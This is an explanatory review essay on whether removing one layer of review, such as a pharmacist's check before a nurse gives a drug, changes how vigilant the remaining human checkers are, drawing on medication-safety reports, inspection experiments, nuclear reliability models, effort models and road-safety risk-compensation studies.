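# Whether removing one review layer changes how vigilant the remaining checkers are

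## What it means to remove a check, and how vigilance is measured

Hospitals, airports, software companies and screening clinics often have several people check the same piece of work before anyone relies on it. Each person, group or tool in such a series is a review layer. Organisations tend to add layers after an accident and remove them when money or staff run short or when a machine can take over. The effect of removing a layer depends partly on how the remaining checkers respond. They may make up some of the loss by checking more carefully, but if they carry on as before, the errors that only the removed layer used to catch will get through.

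Hospital medication is a convenient example. A doctor writes an order, a pharmacist compares it with the patient's allergies, other drugs and usual doses, and a nurse fetches the drug and gives it. The pharmacist, who checks the order first, is the upstream checker, and the nurse is the downstream checker. Nearly all US hospitals keep drugs on the ward in automated dispensing cabinets. Many of these stay locked until a pharmacist approves the order, but an override function lets a nurse open them in an emergency without waiting for approval. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Problems Associated with Automated Dispensing Cabinets* (2005) describes a patient who received two doses of the antibiotic Zosyn, one in the emergency department and one on a medical unit, before a pharmacist read the order and noticed a documented penicillin allergy. In another case, a pharmacist saw that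 a patient was allergic to the morphine ordered and telephoned the doctor, but the nurse had already used the override and given the dose. Neither patient was seriously harmed.

*Analyzing override patterns in profiled automated dispensing cabinets* (Said, Joosub and colleagues) warns that overrides, which skip the pharmacist's check, leave nurses to review complex orders alone, and that nurses may overlook incorrect ones. That is plausible, but incident reports cannot establish it. Grissinger (2015), in *Medication Errors Involving Overrides of Healthcare Technology*, analysed 583 reports from Pennsylvania over two years, of which 449 involved dispensing cabinets. Hospitals file such reports when something has gone wrong, so the reports cover nurses who missed an error but hardly any who took extra care, such as rereading the allergy list, because they knew no pharmacist had checked the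 order. Grissinger also cites a review of 470 overrides in which 11.7% departed from the written order. That review gives a rate for overrides but no matching rate for drugs that a pharmacist had approved first.

### What kind of check is it?

People check in parallel when they work at the same time, like two pilots watching an autopilot, and sequentially when one follows the other. A sequential check is blinded if the second checker does not see the first one's findings, and nonblinded otherwise.

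In an independent double check, two people each carry out the whole check without sharing information, which is a stricter requirement than blinding alone. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), gives the example of a pharmacist who recalculates a chemotherapy dose, prepares the syringe and compares it with the order. A nurse then recalculates the dose from the order and compares the result with the syringe. In a primed double check, one person tells the other what to expect and the other confirms it. For example, a nurse primes a colleague by holding up a syringe, saying it contains 5 units of insulin and asking the colleague to check it.

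Actual practice is looser than these definitions. Watson and Sides (2018), in *Check Mate*, a review of checking in high-hazard industries, found that "double-checking" in health care can mean going over one's own work. ISMP cites a survey in which only a quarter of practitioners thought independence essential to a double check, while three-quarters preferred to do it together. Human Reliability's *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, by a safety consultant who once observed hospital wards, describes what nurses there called the goldfish check, in which someone held up a bag of saline at a distance and a colleague could confirm only that it had no goldfish in it. Abolishing such a check formally removes a layer but very little actual checking, so a study that finds no harm from dropping "double checks" may only have found that the checks were poor.

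### Four changes that arrive together

Vigilance is the effort and attention a checker gives. Two well-known ideas suggest that removing a review layer should increase it. In social loafing, people put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Psychologists link this mainly to how visible each person's contribution is. In risk compensation, people take less care when a protection is added and more when one is removed. Both ideas are too coarse to apply directly to the nurse, because removing the pharmacist changes up to four things in the nurse's situation.

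A nurse may or may not know that a check is missing. A nurse who presses the override button knows that no pharmacist has approved the order. A nurse whose pharmacist has started approving orders without reading them has lost much the same protection but doesn't know it. Only the first nurse can decide to take more care, and that decision depends on how dangerous the missing check feels. Human Reliability describes ward nurses who checked potent drugs and a new colleague's work more closely but relaxed over saline, even though staff can confuse it with other drugs.

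The nurse also loses the pharmacist's verdict. An approval is useful information, but it can also lead the next checker to look less carefully. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), volunteers searched simulated mammograms for a rare letter E. Second inspectors, who saw marks supposedly left by a partner, spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. They also raised fewer false alarms than either group. A good part of the gap between first and second inspectors may come from first inspectors working harder because a colleague would see their marks, though the difference in time between first inspectors and people working alone narrowly missed statistical significance. If so, removing a downstream checker could make the upstream one less careful.

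More errors reach the nurse, since the pharmacist no longer stops any. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold. A nurse who sees more bad orders may therefore catch a larger share of them without deciding to be more careful. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity makes people demand more evidence before they report a target, but does not reliably change their ability to tell a target from a harmless item. If a nurse catches more errors because of this effect, the nurse should also call doctors more often about orders that were fine.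 The effect may be small on a ward. The shift in how much evidence people demanded grew with the gap in prevalence, and the studies compared rare targets with targets present about half the time. Removing one pharmacist is likely to change prevalence far less. The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, which nurses seldom do.

Removing a check may increase or reduce the remaining checkers' workload. A nurse who takes over the pharmacist's questions about interactions and doses has more to do, and pressure of work is a common reason for skipping checks. Human Reliability describes two nurses left with twelve patients overnight, two of whom needed constant one-to-one attention. The nurses did not keep to the rule that two people check every intravenous infusion. But in *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication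 administration error detection?* (2026), a randomised simulation trial with nurses, the independent double check took almost five minutes longer for each set of medications. Abolishing a second nurse's check would free some of that time, which nurses could spend on checking properly alone.

These changes can have opposite effects, and an overall result for "removing a check" combines them. Suppose nurses on one ward catch more errors after a removal. They may have decided to be more careful, stopped relying on an approval, or simply begun encountering errors more often. These explanations lead to different predictions for the next ward, especially if nobody tells the nurses there about the change.

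### Removing a layer, replacing it, or moving it

Many apparent removals are replacements. If a technician takes over from the pharmacist, or software screens the order, the nurse still has an earlier check to rely on, so there is less reason to expect extra care. The nurse may even relax if the replacement seems more reliable than the pharmacist was. Pinker's *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?* reports an experiment in which 44 volunteers looked for faults in electronic components. Those who re-inspected parts that a robot had already examined did about 20% worse than those who worked alone.

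A replacement check also catches different errors. ISMP considers barcode scanning more reliable than a second nurse for confirming the right drug, dose and patient, but prefers a second person at the bedside for catching a wrongly programmed infusion pump or a mixed-up line. When a hospital swaps one for the other, the new check misses different errors, and the remaining nurse has to know which ones to know where to take extra care.

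An override is another variant, because it often postpones the pharmacist's check. Grissinger describes a nurse who misread the figure 2 in a comment about the blood thinner warfarin as a 2 mg dose, although nobody had ordered the drug. The pharmacy found the mistake the next day while reviewing its list of overrides. Such a late check may teach the hospital something, but it comes too late to protect the patient. It could still affect the nurse's vigilance, because the nurse knows that someone will look at the override in the morning.

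### Effort, detection and what the whole series catches

People who debate whether the remaining checkers "make up for" a lost check often conflate three outcomes: how hard one checker works, what share of errors that checker finds, and what share the whole series of checkers finds.

Effort is the easiest to record, as time spent or as the area or number of items inspected. Cymek blurred the images and had volunteers move a small sharpening window over them with the mouse, while the computer logged how much of each image they uncovered and for how long. Neither measure guarantees that people noticed what they inspected. Volunteers uncovered nearly nine-tenths of the images, but those working alone found about four in ten targets.

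A checker's detection rate is the share of errors they find among those put before them. The joint detection rate is the share of all errors that at least one layer finds, and it is the rate that matters to the patient. In an invented hospital with 100 faulty orders, the pharmacist stops 70 and the nurse stops 15 of the remaining 30, so the nurse's detection rate is 50% and the joint rate is 85%. The hospital then drops the pharmacist's review, and the nurse, alarmed, works harder and stops 65 of the 100. The nurse is now more vigilant, with a detection rate of 65%, but the joint rate has fallen to 65%, and 35 faulty orders reach patients instead of 15.

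With the same numbers, a plain count of catches is misleading. The nurse's catches rose from 15 to 65, but they would have risen to 50 even if the nurse had taken no extra care and the detection rate had stayed at 50%. A manager could have mistaken that rise to 50 for a large increase in vigilance.

Even the detection rate can overstate the nurse's vigilance, because the pharmacist did not remove errors at random. ISMP distinguishes errors that arise in one person's thinking, such as a miscalculated dose, from errors caused by the surroundings, such as a badly designed label. A second person rarely repeats the first kind but can easily make the second. The errors that got past the pharmacist therefore probably included a high share of the second kind. Once the pharmacist's review stops, the nurse also sees the errors that are easier to catch, and the detection rate rises because the average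 error is easier to find.

One way to measure vigilance is to plant known errors, called seeded errors, in the work and see whether checkers find them. The investigator knows how many were planted and can keep their difficulty constant before and after a removal. ISMP cites a study that put artificial errors into medication carts and sample pharmacy orders, where an independent double check found 95% of them. Airports do something similar by projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. However, planting errors makes errors seem more common, which can itself increase vigilance. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that planted targets raised detection of the real ones from 68.7% to 74.4% in one experiment. The rise was about eight percentage points for the kind of target they planted most often and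 three for the other kind. Keeping the seeding rate constant before and after the removal reduces this problem, but the checkers would still appear somewhat more vigilant than they normally are.

The three outcomes do not have to change together, though they did in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, an experiment on people supervising an automated system. Participants who shared the job and expected no individual feedback made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures each, and the pair did no better than one person alone. In Cymek's mammogram task, measuring only effort would have missed nearly all of the second person's contribution. Second inspectors who saw a partner's marks searched about as much of each image as people working alone, but when the investigators combined first and second inspectors' results for the last block of images, the pairs found 6.1 of nine targets, compared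 with 3.2 for a person alone.

### Why the same people should be watched before and after

Most experiments on shared checking compare people who work alone throughout with people who work in pairs throughout. In one of these, the randomised trial of independent double checks, experienced nurses detected more errors in pairs than alone, but nurses early in their careers did not. The trial is good evidence about what a second nurse adds, but weaker evidence about what happens when the second nurse leaves. Random assignment addresses the concern that the two groups contain different sorts of people, but it cannot give the solo group a history of working with a partner.

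That history may matter a good deal. At a UK nuclear operator, Watson and Sides found that two-person checks had become habitual, with little genuine appraisal, and that staff believed someone else would spot any errors. Someone who has signed forms this way for ten years may continue to do so after the second signature is no longer required. Some laboratory evidence supports this kind of carry-over. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short run of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report a target, and they remained so after targets became rare again. Removing a check could also make people more vigilant for a time. ISMP warns that staff often resist giving up a double check they have come to rely on, and a nurse who is anxious about the change might check intensely for a month and then settle down. A comparison with people who always worked alone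 would show neither pattern.

Cymek's second experiment comes close to a real removal of a check. For three blocks of images, the second inspectors saw a correct mark on every target, supposedly made by their partner. In the fourth block, the marks stopped without explanation. The inspectors searched as much of each image as before, perhaps slightly more, and found an average of 3.05 of the nine targets. They missed about two-thirds of the targets, whereas the supposed partner had marked every one in the earlier blocks. Their performance fell to roughly the level of people who had worked alone throughout (3.21), with no sign that they exceeded it. With only about twenty people in each group and nine targets, the experiment can't rule out a modest compensating effort. Because the removal was unannounced, it also doesn't show how people behave when they know a check is gone.

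Before-and-after comparisons can mislead because people behave differently when watched and because their behaviour drifts over time. Human Reliability describes a deputy ward sister who followed every procedure in the morning but after lunch waved away a colleague who asked for a second check. In Cymek's blinded experiment, average search time fell from 8.8 to 6.9 seconds an image over the session, even though nobody lost a partner or any marks. Without a comparison group, researchers would have read that fall as declining vigilance and attributed it to whatever had changed in the meantime. In the experiment where the marks stopped, the second inspectors' steady coverage stands out only because coverage in the other groups was falling. The most informative field study would therefore follow the same nurses through the removal and for some months afterwards, alongside a similar ward that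 keeps its pharmacist.

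## What theory predicts about the remaining checkers

Suppose two checkers each find 70% of errors independently, so that one missing an error doesn't make the other more likely to miss it. The second checker finds 70% of the 30% that the first let through, so together they catch 91%. A third checker of the same quality raises the total to 97.3%. Cymek uses these figures to show how much redundancy should help in theory. If nobody's behaviour changes, going from three checkers to two therefore lowers the share of errors caught by about 6 percentage points, and going from two to one lowers it by 21. To make up fully for a lost partner, a lone checker would have to miss only 9% of errors instead of 30%.

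Real pairs usually catch less than 91%. Both people may tend to miss the same errors, or each may try less hard because a colleague is also checking. The two explanations lead to different forecasts of what happens when one person leaves.

### Shared difficulty and reduced effort

If half the errors are easy and half are hard, the same two checkers could each find 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, which still averages 70%. Together they would catch 99% of the easy errors and 75% of the hard ones, or 87% overall, even though neither has become less vigilant. In general, the pair's miss rate is the square of the average miss rate (0.09 here) plus the variance of the miss rate across errors (0.04), so a second checker adds less when errors differ more in difficulty.

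Two independent checkers who would each find 70% of errors alone, but who ease off to 64% when they share the job, together catch 87%. This is the same total as for the pair who work at full effort but find the same errors hard. A manager who knew only the joint detection rate could not tell the two pairs apart until one member left. In the pair with hard errors, detection then falls to 70%, because the remaining checker has no lost effort to recover. In the pair that eased off, it falls to 70% if the remaining checker returns to full effort, and to 64% if old habits persist.

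In the pair with hard errors, removing the upstream checker raises the downstream checker's detection rate by 13 points, because a larger share of the errors that reach the downstream checker are easy. With both checkers in place, the downstream checker receives 30 of every 100 errors, 25 of them hard, and finds 17, or 57%. With the upstream checker gone, the downstream checker receives all 100 and finds 70 while working exactly as before.

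### How nuclear engineers put a number on dependence

Engineers who estimate the risk of reactor accidents need a figure for how far one person's failure goes together with another's. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, described a method called THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which grades dependence at five levels. Each level moves the second person's chance of failing some part of the way from its ordinary value towards certainty. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, put the five equations into a single expression. If m is the second checker's ordinary miss rate and w the weight for dependence, then

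chance that the second misses, given that the first missed = w + (1 − w)m

The weights are 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1. With a miss rate of 30% for each checker, they give these results:

| Dependence | Second checker's miss rate after a first miss | Value at m = 0.3 | Pair's joint detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | m | 30% | 91% |
| Low | (1 + 19m)/20 | 33.5% | 90% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6m)/7 | 40% | 88% |
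| High | (1 + m)/2 | 65% | 80.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 70% |

The pair with easy and hard errors has a weight of about 0.19, a little above moderate dependence. At complete dependence, the second checker contributes nothing, so removing it loses nothing.

The evidence for these weights is weak. According to Yang and Park, the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them as data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park's preliminary estimates, from students running a simplified reactor simulator, range from about 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions. Each estimate depends on only one or two trials in which both actions failed. The same operator performed both actions in each pair, one after the other, which is a different situation from one person checking another's work.

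Swain and Guttmann's handbook estimated that a routine check with a written checklist misses about 10% of errors, but it advised analysts to assume that a second checker misses half of what the first one missed, and to count no benefit from a third. It cites an experiment with experienced electronics inspectors in which the first inspection found 45% of defects and the next two found about 15% more each. If the inspections had been independent and equally good, the second would have found roughly 25% and the third 14%, so only the second fell short. After the sixth, further inspections found essentially nothing. The inspectors knew they were in an experiment and took it as a challenge, and Swain and Guttmann expected later checkers in a real plant to be less motivated. Under their rule, removing a third routine checker would not change the error rate estimated in a plant's risk analysis.

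A THERP weight is limited for forecasting the effects of a removal, though, because it doesn't separate the causes of dependence. Swain and Guttmann describe a checker who trusts the operator, expects the work to be right, and so overlooks an error in plain view. That expectation might fade if the trusted person left. If the dependence came from a badly printed label instead, the label would still mislead whoever remained. Both causes can produce the same joint rate of 80.5%.

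### How far would effort have to fall?

An extra check probably doesn't make everyone relax so much that the work would be safer without it. Swain and Guttmann called a version of this belief, about operators who know that someone will check their work, a misconception, and the arithmetic supports them. If the checker misses 10% of errors, the operator would have to make more than ten times as many errors with the check as without it before more errors got through.

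Suppose a checker working alone finds 70% of errors, and each of two independent checkers in series finds a share d. The pair misses (1 − d)² of all errors, which equals the lone checker's 30% when d = 1 − √0.3, or about 45%. Removing one checker therefore improves total detection only if sharing the task had lowered each checker's rate from 70% to below about 45%, a fall of more than a third, and the remaining checker returns to 70%. If the remaining checker recovers only to 60%, removal helps only if each had been finding less than 37%.

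The better checkers are when working alone, the smaller the percentage drop in their detection rate that cancels the benefit of sharing the work. If a lone checker finds 90% of errors, sharing does net harm once each of two checkers finds less than 68%, a drop of about a quarter. In the automation-monitoring experiment, people who shared the job each found 25% fewer failures. A drop of that size is close to break-even for very good checkers and well short of it for mediocre ones. Shared difficulty raises the break-even point slightly, from 45% to 47% with the mix of easy and hard errors above, if effort falls in proportion on both kinds. When a series goes from three checkers to two who then find 70% each, removal helps only if each of the three had been finding less than 55%.

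### A small model of effort

Could people with ordinary motives relax that much? A simple model shows how they might. It is an illustration and nobody has fitted it to data. Each checker suffers a loss L when an error gets through and pays an effort cost of kd²/2 to achieve a detection rate d, so that each further gain in detection costs more than the last. A lone checker minimises

L(1 − d) + kd²/2

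At the margin, more detection saves L and takes kd of effort, so the checker stops at d = L/k. This value, a, measures how conscientious the checker is when working alone.

In a pair, an error gets through only if both miss it, and each person minimises

L(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) + kd₁²/2

The best choice is now d₁ = a(1 − d₂), because there is less to gain from looking when the colleague finds more of the errors. If the two checkers are alike, each finds a share a/(1 + a) of the errors. At a = 0.7 that is 41%, which is below the break-even point, and the pair catches 65% of errors where one person alone would catch 70%. Less conscientious people do better in pairs. At a = 0.5, each finds a third of the errors and together they find 56%, compared with 50% for one person alone. In this model, adding a second checker reduces the share of errors caught only when a is above 0.618, meaning that one person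 alone would catch more than about 62% of them.

At a = 0.7, each checker's combined burden of effort and losses is about 28% lower in the pair than alone, so staff might sincerely defend a double check that lets more errors through.

In the same model, the effect of removing a checker depends on how many there are. Removing one of two raises the share of errors caught from 65% to 70%, but removing one of three lowers it from 69% to 65%. Four checkers catch 72%. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, worked out the general case for a team whose members all suffer when an error slips past everyone. Each member tries less as the team grows, but the team still catches more errors provided that a 1% rise in a member's miss rate cuts the cost of a little extra effort by more than 1%. With the quadratic cost used here, that condition holds when each person finds fewer than half the errors.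 It fails for a lone checker, who finds 70%, and holds for each member of a pair, who finds 41%, which is why adding a second checker lowers the share caught and adding a third raises it.

The pessimistic result depends on strong assumptions. Nobody sees or rewards effort, both people suffer the same loss and only when both miss the error, and neither takes any pride in the work. If a fraction s of the loss instead follows a person's own miss even when the colleague catches the error, through embarrassment or a note in the record, each member of the pair finds a/(1 + a(1 − s)). At a = 0.7, the pair catches as many errors as the lone checker once s reaches about 22%, so a modest amount of personal accountability is enough to stop the second check from reducing the total caught. When s is 100%, the pair's catch rate returns to 91%. Dividing the blame lowers the catch rate. If each person bears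 only half of L, each finds 26% of errors and the pair catches 45%.

It is harder to hold people accountable for their work when later reviewers correct their mistakes. *Washed Out by the Crowd?* (2026) models an analyst who chooses how hard to work, unobserved, and whose report then passes through reviewers. An employer could judge the analyst by whether the final report is correct or by whether it agrees with the first one. Suppose the reviewers preserve 95% of correct reports and repair 70% of mistaken ones. The final report is then correct 95% of the time when the first was correct and 70% of the time when it was mistaken, a gap of 25 percentage points. It agrees with the first report 95% of the time when the first was correct and 30% of the time when it was mistaken, a gap of 65 points. Agreement is the better sign of careful work when reviewers repair more than half of mistakes. Removing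 the reviewers leaves the analyst's mistakes in the final report, which may encourage more care, but only if somebody eventually learns the truth. It also leaves the employer with no second report to compare.

### What motivates people who share a task

Psychologists explain loafing in similar terms. In their 1993 collective effort model, Steven Karau and Kipling Williams proposed that people work hard on a shared task to the extent that they expect their effort to affect the group's result and that result to bring them something they value. Schimmel and Daniel, in *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, emphasise that people lose these expectations when nobody can identify or reward their contribution, or when it seems redundant. The task also has to be meaningful to the person doing it.

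In a 1974 experiment, Ingham and colleagues separated lost motivation from poor coordination by blindfolding volunteers and having them pull a rope. Those who believed that others were pulling with them pulled less hard, even though they were alone and had nobody to coordinate with. Some of the shortfall in real groups must therefore come from people trying less. Removing a review layer can similarly separate reduced effort from shared difficulty.

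On this account, whether removing a review layer restores vigilance depends on why vigilance had fallen. A nurse who eased off because the pharmacist would catch anything serious now has a reason to look harder. If the nurse eased off because the hospital never records who found what, working alone changes less than one might expect, since the hospital still doesn't record what the nurse misses. A nurse who regards the whole check as a ritual has no more reason to do it well after the pharmacist leaves. The effort model covers only the first case.

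Colleagues can also raise effort, in which case removing one may lower it. Cymek notes that the mere presence of another person tends to improve performance on simple, well-practised tasks, and that people may compete when others can see who contributed what. People may also try harder to make up for a weak partner, which is called social compensation. Swain and Guttmann allowed for something like this when they lowered their estimated miss rate from 10% to 5% for special one-off checks, such as a supervisor checking a novice.

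The partner's quality also matters a good deal in the effort model. A checker with a = 0.7 chooses a detection rate of 63% when the partner finds only 10% of errors, but 7% when the partner finds 90%. If the weak partner leaves, the remaining checker's rate rises from 63% to 70%, and the joint rate rises from 67% to 70%. If the strong partner leaves, the remaining checker's rate rises much more, from 7% to 70%, but the joint rate falls from 91% to 70%.

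In the model, checkers never work harder alongside others than they would alone. But people may do so to compensate for a weak colleague, and they might relax when that colleague leaves.

### Sagan's case against redundancy, and the replies

The best-known argument that extra protection can backfire comes from the political scientist Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He was replying to experts who urged the United States to post more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001. Sagan argued that more guards might produce less security for three reasons. First, an added component can cause the whole system to fail, as when a fire in an extra aircraft engine destroys the plane or a new guard is working for the attackers. Second, guards may shirk because they expect others to act. Third, an organisation that feels safer may take more risks, a form of risk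 compensation.

The shirking argument bears most closely on checkers, but its strength depends heavily on how the shirking is calculated. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that Sagan's illustration starts with a guard who is 75% effective and subtracts 15 percentage points from everyone's effectiveness for each guard added. If the guards are otherwise independent, two together are 84% effective, three are 83% effective, four are 76% effective, and six are completely ineffective. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every addition, which makes two guards 87% effective, three 90% and four 92%. Removing the third guard therefore slightly improves security under Sagan's rule but lowers it by more than three percentage points under Bunn's, although either assumption could be described as "15% shirking".

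Bunn thought the multiplying version more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, so their managers evidently don't believe that each guard's effectiveness drops to zero once there are a handful of guards. That is a reasonable objection to a drop to zero, but experienced managers can be wrong about milder shirking. Bunn made a better point when he noted that there was no public data on how each guard's effectiveness changes as guards are added. He proposed collecting it from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage, but warned that guards who know they are being tested may shirk less than usual.

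He also argued that a larger force can strengthen each guard's resolve. Some guards said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned, and having more guards might give them a reason to stay. Similarly, a lone checker who faces more work and more errors after a layer is removed might conclude that thorough checking is no longer feasible and only glance at the work. The effort model excludes this possibility because it is built so that a lone checker always tries harder than a member of a pair.

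Other replies questioned whether guards are a fair example of redundancy. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan reports George Apostolakis's objection that one guard cannot necessarily do the whole job, so adding another doesn't duplicate a complete safeguard. Many review layers also overlap only partly. A pharmacist and a nurse both check the dose, but only the nurse can see whether the drug is going into the right patient. Ghaffarzadegan also built a simulation of Sagan's three mechanisms. Security fell as the force grew because of disloyal guards, while shirking made the extra guards less useful and worsened the damage from disloyal ones. The simulation used no field data, so it tests whether Sagan's argument is internally consistent but not how strong shirking is in practice.

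A reviewer who introduces errors while trying to correct sound work is similar to the disloyal guard, though not an exact counterpart. Without such a reviewer, the only argument for removing a check is that it makes the other checkers put in less effort, and that reduction has to be large.

### What reaches the downstream checker

The removed layer's position in the series also matters. Suppose 2% of a hospital's orders contain an error and the pharmacist corrects 70% of those. Of 1,000 orders, 20 start out faulty and 6 are still faulty when they reach the nurse, an error rate of 0.6%. Without the pharmacist, all 20 reach the nurse, which is a rate of 2% and more than three times as many errors.

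If the two checks are independent and the nurse finds 70% of the errors present both before and after the other check is removed, the nurse would catch about 14 errors per 1,000 orders instead of 4, and about 6 would reach patients instead of 2. To keep harm at its old level, the nurse would have to find 91%, the rate the two checks achieved together. Because the nurse would encounter errors more often, a weaker low-prevalence effect might produce a small part of that increase.

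For a downstream checker, relying on a colleague and responding to a low error rate are much the same calculation, because the term (1 − d₂) in the effort model is the fraction of errors that the colleague misses. A nurse who had never heard of the pharmacist, but knew that only 0.6% of orders were wrong, would have the same reason to ease off as one who trusted the pharmacist completely. Such a nurse could also adjust to an unannounced removal, given enough time to notice it. At 50 orders a shift and a steady 70% detection rate, the nurse catches about one error every five shifts while the pharmacist is there and about seven every ten shifts afterwards. It could take weeks to distinguish that increase from chance.

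If the hospital drops the nurse's check instead, the pharmacist has no such clue. The orders coming in still have a 2% error rate, and the work looks the same as before. The only difference is that nurses no longer call occasionally about a mistake they have spotted, and the pharmacist could easily take the lack of calls as a sign that fewer mistakes are getting through.

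## Do people take more care when a protection is removed?

In the effort model, a checker who loses a colleague has more to gain from checking carefully, and so takes more care. Researchers have tested the same idea in road safety for half a century, because safety rules and equipment change often and governments count the deaths. Most of their studies examine added protections, such as seat belts, but the smaller number that examine removed protections are more relevant to removing a review layer.

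### Partial and full compensation

The economist Sam Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, studied the rules that from the 1960s required American cars to have seat belts and other safety equipment. He argued that drivers trade safety against "driving intensity", which includes speed and thrills. A belt makes fast driving less likely to kill the driver, so the driver does more of it. His data, for 1947 to 1972, suggested that drivers had offset the whole benefit this way and that some of the deaths had shifted to pedestrians. But Vrolix (2006) points out in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* that the theory doesn't predict how much of the benefit drivers will offset.

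In the psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, people have a target level of risk and keep comparing it with the risk they perceive. If a new device makes the road feel less risky than their target, they take more chances until the two match again. Wilde therefore predicted that people compensate fully in the long run, and that only a change in the target has a lasting effect. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) extends the theory to work in general, suggesting that training, fatigue and workplace design only marginally affect accidents per hour of a task.

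Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a book chapter on how drivers react to safety measures, offers a formula that separates the two theories. If a change would alter safety by E when nobody behaves differently, and it actually alters safety by A, then

A = (1 + f)E

where f describes how people respond. It is 0 if they carry on as before and −1 if they compensate completely. Values in between mean partial compensation. Below −1, people more than undo the change, and above 0, their response adds to it. Wilde's theory requires −1 in the long run, whereas Peltzman's allows anything from −1 to 0.

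The formula also works for losses. For the earlier pair of independent checkers who each find 70% of errors, the expected loss when one leaves is 21 percentage points. If the remaining checker improves to 80%, the actual loss is 11 points and f is about −0.5, so extra care has made up for roughly half of the expected loss.

Wilde's version fits the record of road deaths poorly. Americans were more than ten times as likely to die per mile travelled in 1921 as in 1988, and the chapter argues that no reasonable conversion from miles to hours would close the gap. A defender can reply that drivers hold perceived risk constant, rather than actual risk. That may be true, but nobody has a good way to measure perceived risk, and the theory would then no longer predict anything about accidents. Knowing that the remaining staff felt as safe as before would also do little to reassure a manager who is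 considering removing a check.

### When people adjust

Vrolix describes four conditions for risk compensation that the injury-prevention researcher James Hedlund proposed in 2000. People must notice the change, be affected by it, have a motive to adjust, and be free to do so.

Drivers notice better brakes the first time they stop hard, but the chapter on Science Serving Society found no case in which road users responded measurably to a safety change they couldn't see. A nurse who uses the override is therefore more likely to take extra care than one whose pharmacist has stopped reading orders without saying so.

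Removing an upstream check affects the remaining checker more directly than removing a downstream one, because removing a downstream check leaves the incoming work unchanged. The effect also depends on what people thought of the old check. Someone who had always regarded a second signature as a formality won't feel exposed without it.

Checkers probably differ most from drivers in their motive for taking more care and their freedom to do so. Slowing down protects the driver's own life and usually adds a few minutes to the trip, while extra checking protects a stranger and takes time that is also needed for other patients or orders. A busy nurse may be alarmed by the loss of a check but unable to do much about it.

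Vrolix also describes six factors proposed by the road-safety researcher Rune Elvik. According to one of them, people are more likely to adjust to a measure if they had already adjusted to the risk it changes. For example, drivers who slowed down because a road was narrow will speed up when it is widened. Similarly, removing a review layer can restore checkers' effort only if they had eased off while it was there.

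People also respond more to measures that prevent accidents than to measures that make accidents less harmful. When researchers in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes, the brakes reduced some kinds of crash and increased others, with no net change in the number. For compulsory seat belts, which matter only in a crash, the chapter's estimate of f is between −0.1 and 0.2. For an upstream checker, a downstream colleague resembles a seat belt, because the colleague limits the damage from the first miss but doesn't prevent it. If checkers respond as drivers do, upstream checkers will change little when that colleague is removed, unless they had been working harder because the colleague would see their mistakes.

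### Seat belts, helmets and masks

Other researchers soon challenged Peltzman's figures. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that the model failed to predict death rates even for years before the rules existed. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the benefit of the equipment was much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the model with richer data and found little or no offsetting, although Garbacz's later studies of belt use in New Zealand and the United States suggested that it does occur.

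Seat-belt laws allow a clearer test because belts don't protect pedestrians. If belted drivers become reckless, deaths outside the car should rise. Harvey and Durbin estimated that after Britain made belts compulsory in 1983, casualties fell by 23% among car drivers, while deaths rose by about 8% among pedestrians and 13% among cyclists. They cautioned that something other than reckless driving might explain the rises.

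Evidence from many states over a long period is less favourable to Peltzman. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found no significant support for compensation. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated that analysis and extended it to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt cut deaths among vehicle occupants by 5% to 9%, and the main estimates showed no rise in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. A few other estimates did show a rise. For example, when the study gave populous states more weight, deaths outside the car rose in most versions after states strengthened an existing law. *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* says most earlier tests supported offsetting, but those tests used aggregate figures, which can't show whether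 the people who buckled up were the ones who drove differently. On this evidence, complete compensation for seat belts looks very unlikely, but a small amount remains possible.

Experiments on individuals have also had mixed results. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless?* describes a Dutch study in which drivers who did not usually wear seat belts put them on at the experimenter's request. With belts on, they drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later. But a test-track study found no systematic change in speed when drivers put belts on or took them off.

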